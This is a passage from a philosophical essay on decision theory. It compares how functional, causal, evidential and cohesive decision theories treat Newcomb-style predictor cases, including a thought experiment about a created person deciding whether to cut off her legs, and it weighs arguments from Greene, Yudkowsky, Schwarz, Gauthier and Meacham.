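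Greene compares the decision theorist to a scientist testing a medicine, except that the theorist's tests are thought experiments. In each test, the theorist varies one thing, holds irrelevant factors fixed and looks at the result. In Newcomb's problem, one can vary the act and hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the contents of the box. Taking both boxes then always yields $1,000 more. Or one can vary the agent's decision theory, and then agents whose theory recommends taking one box tend to get the million. Greene thinks the two sides disagree about what to vary, and that arguing over the right formula for expected utility is a distraction.

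A fair test of a theory has to meet some conditions. The agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and the rewards must not depend on which theory they follow. Otherwise a demon who killed all CDT agents would count against CDT, which Greene compares to rejecting a flu treatment because someone poisoned the patients who received it. The creation case meets these conditions, since the predictor wants people who will cut and doesn't care what theory leads them to do it. (Procreation, in which your father follows FDT by stipulation, is more doubtful.)

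However, Greene also says that the test begins when the agent can first adopt a decision theory. An agent's theory has no influence on a prediction made before she was born. Comparing results would then measure how successful an "agent generator" is, and Greene considers that a fascinating question in some contexts but not a question about the agent's rationality.

Greene does not discuss the creation case, but Greene's test clearly implies that the created person should keep her legs. The test was designed to vindicate people who decline a thousand dollars they can see. The figures 5.94 and 0.10 compare agent generators, but from the time she can first adopt a theory, theories that recommend keeping her legs bring her 10 and theories that recommend cutting bring her 6.

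An FDT agent could object that Greene counts only causal effects. If the test also counted whatever depends subjunctively on her decision procedure, it would have to begin with the predictor's calculation, and cutting would do better. But omnizoid has no reason to accept this revision, because it assumes FDT's view of which dependencies matter.

On Meacham's account, the argument also seems not to count against the keeper. He thinks it counts against a theory when an ideal follower can expect in advance to do better with one option but will choose another. He considers an agent who knows the contents of both boxes from the moment she first has any beliefs. She never expected to get rich by taking one box, so the argument does not apply to her. The created person has likewise known that she exists for as long as she has known anything, and never expected to gain by cutting.

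Someone might reply that we should score her by objective chances, since a keeper's chance of existing was only 1%. Meacham rejects a similar move in his own example because an agent whose initial beliefs don't match the chances has faulty beliefs. But being certain that one exists isn't faulty, so his objection doesn't apply here, and a defender of cutting can still use the objective chances. Using them, however, means averaging over possible people again.

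### What makes a problem fair

CDT agents sometimes complain that Newcomb's problem is rigged against them. Yudkowsky tried in 2010 to say exactly when such a complaint is justified. He calls a problem *action-determined* if the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except what she has actually done. It is *decision-determined* if the outcome may also depend on what sort of choice she makes, even before she makes it. A predictor who hates the followers of some theory and punishes them whatever they choose fails both tests. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined. (Nozick's original version isn't even decision-determined, because his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone he expects to choose by tossing a coin.)

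No agent can beat a CDT agent on action-determined problems. Yudkowsky invents a counterpart, Gloria, who works out which type of decision has the best expected outcome and then decides that way. By construction, no agent can beat Gloria on decision-determined problems. Each agent is unbeatable on a class of problems that suits its way of choosing, so the dispute is about which class to care about. Yudkowsky prefers the wider class because real people can partly read one another's characters. He says he has not shown that CDT is irrational, only that a CDT agent facing decision-determined problems would wish to be Gloria.

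Read strictly, Yudkowsky's definition of a decision-determined problem excludes the creation case. It allows a problem to refer only to decisions that the agent "does definitely face at some point", and someone the predictor rejects never faces any decision. Gloria's record is then not evidence about it. But the strict reading also excludes Parfit's hitchhiker, since a traveller left in the desert never decides whether to pay. Yudkowsky calls that problem the best intuitive case for taking dispositions into account, so he probably intended a broader definition. In 2017 he and Soares instead required that the outcome depend only on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior in the dilemma at hand". This includes the creation case, because what a rejected person would have done is counterfactual behaviour.

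In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what "depend" means in this condition. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means something closer to causal dependence, a CDT agent will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box over which she has no control. Schwarz grants that on one reading FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same complaint more bluntly, saying that FDT agents get the most of the utility that depends on their algorithms, while CDT agents get the most of the utility that their acts cause. EDT agents can make a similar claim. In the smoking lesion problem, for instance, they abstain and are on average healthier.

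### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz challenges the idea of fairness with Newcomb's Revenge, the case on which the example of the second predictor who favoured keepers is based. There are the usual two boxes, but a demon has put the million in the opaque one only if you would take both boxes in the *ordinary* Newcomb problem.

A reader asked whether an FDT agent couldn't take one box in Newcomb's problem and two in Revenge. Schwarz replied that of course everyone takes both boxes in Revenge. But people committed to one-boxing in the original problem leave with $1,000, while those committed to two-boxing in it leave with $1,001,000.

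Defenders of FDT may call the demon unfair, but Schwarz doesn't see why. The original predictor in effect gives a million dollars to anyone he believes has a one-boxing disposition, and this demon does the same for a two-boxing disposition. Greene's conditions don't exclude Revenge either, because the demon responds to a predicted choice, not to a theory. Greene suspects that no decision theory is best in every appropriate test.

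The two problems still differ, because the demon examines a choice that the player isn't making. No decision she could reach about the boxes in front of her would match what he examined. The predictors in Newcomb's problem and the creation case examine the choice the agent is making. Revenge therefore doesn't affect FDT's advice about cutting, but it weakens the general claim that followers of FDT end up better off, which an argument from success depends on.

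Another reader answered that problems like Newcomb's are common and revengeful demons are rare. People constantly judge character to decide whom to trust, and trustworthy people benefit. Schwarz wondered how much of this depends on assuming that people want only money or pleasure. Real people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another, so they have other reasons to keep their word. Even if the reader is right, nobody faces the creation case in everyday life, so the fact that trust is common supports cutting only if we have already accepted FDT as a general rule.

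### Being the right type and doing the right thing

omnizoid can grant that it is good to be a cutter. In a passage quoted by Heighn, omnizoid calls FDT a fine account of what type of agent to be, at least in many circumstances, but "a completely terrible account of rationality". Parfit had drawn the same line in *Reasons and Persons*. He argued that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, and that acting on the disposition is still irrational when the time comes.

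The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed in 1986. Greene reports that he called a disposition rational if someone who holds it can expect to do at least as well as with any other, and thought that acting on a disposition is rational if adopting it is. Taken literally, even this view doesn't favour cutting, because only people who exist hold dispositions, and someone disposed to keep her legs can expect 10.

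By 1993 Gauthier had retreated to the view that following through on a plan is rational only if it leaves you better off than if you had never committed yourself to the plan. A traveller who pays her rescuer passes this test, because she would have stayed in the desert if she had not been willing to pay. Someone fails it if she threatens retaliation, does not deter the attack, and then retaliates even though this does her great harm. The person who burns to death in Bomb also fails, since with a different disposition she would have lost only $100.

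Cutting off one's legs seems to pass Gauthier's later test, if we treat a disposition as a plan and allow comparisons with never existing. The cutter has 6, and without her disposition she would almost certainly have had 0. The test therefore separates the creation case from the examples that make FDT look worst. But the test is only a necessary condition, and the created person never committed herself to anything.

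Heighn argues that asking whether X is the wise choice is the same as asking whether an X-ing agent is the right type to be. Heighn's reason is that an agent does X only if her decision procedure returns X, and anyone with such a procedure is by definition an X-ing agent.

Heighn is right that an agent's act always matches her type, but this doesn't favour cutting, because the two match whether or not the created person takes her existence as known. If she does, she wants to be one of the ten keepers and should keep her legs. If she doesn't, she wants to be a cutter and should cut. In this debate, omnizoid takes her existence as known when asking what she should do, but not when asking what type of agent she should want to be. Heighn doesn't take it as known for either question.

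omnizoid's way of asking is not arbitrary. "What type would it be good to be?" is naturally a question about how the predictor treats each type, while "what should I do?" comes from someone who knows that he has finished. Bentham's Bulldog adds that FDT's supporters need an argument against distinguishing useful dispositions from rational ones, since an argument from success assumes that there is no such distinction. That seems correct, and Heighn's equivalence does not supply the argument.

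Bentham's Bulldog also holds that decision theories are about what it is rational to do, not which dispositions are worth having or how to program an AI. So Bentham's Bulldog can agree that a designer should make the created person a cutter without thinking that the cutter acts rationally.

Bentham's Bulldog cites expert opinion as a further reason to doubt FDT, claiming that nearly all the decision theorists who have considered it reject it, while many beginners find something like it attractive. These are one writer's impressions, not survey results, and they concern FDT in particular. Greene's article, in an academic volume on Newcomb's problem, defends the broader idea that theories should recommend leaving the visible thousand, and mentions FDT as a possible way to implement it.

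### Reading FDT as a theory of commitment

The 2026 "commitment theory" proposal accepts the distinction between useful and rational, and classes FDT as useful. Everyone agrees that it would be useful to bind oneself in advance to refuse blackmail. The proposal generalises this into a "great commitment", made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Commitment theory is then about how we should make our future selves irrational, while decision theory remains the account of which choices are rational. Someone who has made the great commitment and later faces the bomb still takes Left, out of loyalty to her past self.

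This is a humane way to describe FDT, and it gives nearly the same advice for problems that begin after the commitment, but the creation case begins before it. Even if the created person makes the great commitment on the first day she can, the predictor has already made his forecast, so she loses 4 and gains nothing by committing herself to cut. According to the proposal, this doesn't matter for real people because nobody was predicting them closely enough beforehand. That is surely true, but the creation case does include such a predictor.

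One could say instead that cutters already have the commitment when they come into existence, because the predictor selects for it. This may explain why 990 people cut off their legs, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to do so, unless loyalty to a disposition they never chose is a reason.

The philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of "resolute choice" has the same limit. A resolute agent carries out her earlier plans because they were best when she made them. Greene points out that she takes both boxes in the usual Newcomb problem if nobody warned her about it, because she had no chance to make a plan beforehand.

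### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham looked for a rule that would not require the agent to have actually made a resolution. He starts from a puzzle with no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Accepting any single piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up at −9. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne replied that this reveals no fault in standard decision theory, because Eve would be fine if she could bind herself to stop. Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself is in a different situation, and that the theory still leads an Eve who can't to −9.

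His alternative, cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. She considers strategies that specify an act for every decision problem she might face, and picks the strategy S with the highest value:

- the sum, over all possible worlds w, of ic(w : S) × u(w)

Here ic is her initial credences, her probabilities before she learned anything, and u(w) is the utility of world w. The colon, which connects strategy and world, can be read evidentially or causally. The formula closely resembles the one for UDT, which Dai had proposed a year earlier, but it doesn't mention decision procedures as mathematical functions. Following it requires no willpower, foresight or earlier promise. Meacham stresses that agents still use what they learn, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence.

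Isaacs and Levinstein explain the theory as advising each agent to follow the plan she would have chosen to be bound by when her life began, before anyone had made any predictions. For most agents, the start of life can come before any predictions, but the created person's life began after the predictor had finished. When her life began, she would have bound herself to keep her legs. She would have bound herself to cut if she had chosen before the prediction, but she didn't exist then.

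The theory's recommendation therefore depends on how we interpret "initial credences". If they are the first credences she actually had, they already reflect her existence, and she keeps her legs. Meacham finds this interpretation arbitrary and prefers the credences a person ought to have with no evidence. If "I exist" counts as evidence, an agent using those credences can give weight to worlds where the predictor rejects her.

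Even then, she cuts only on the evidential reading of the colon, because on the causal reading her strategy cannot influence a forecast made before she existed. Greene raises a related worry about Newcomb's problem. An agent stripped of all her evidence can't tell whether she is living before or after the prediction. If the predictor is nearly perfect, one-boxing is best only if her probability of living before the prediction is more than about 0.001. For the created person that probability is zero, since her whole life comes after the prediction.

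The evidential reading gives 5.94 for cutting and 0.10 for keeping, at least if she still assumes the predictor is there when she sets aside her evidence. But Greene rejects this reading because it implies that people shouldn't smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Similarly, an agent who follows it would cut off her legs even if the creator only tested embryos for a gene, while an FDT agent would not.
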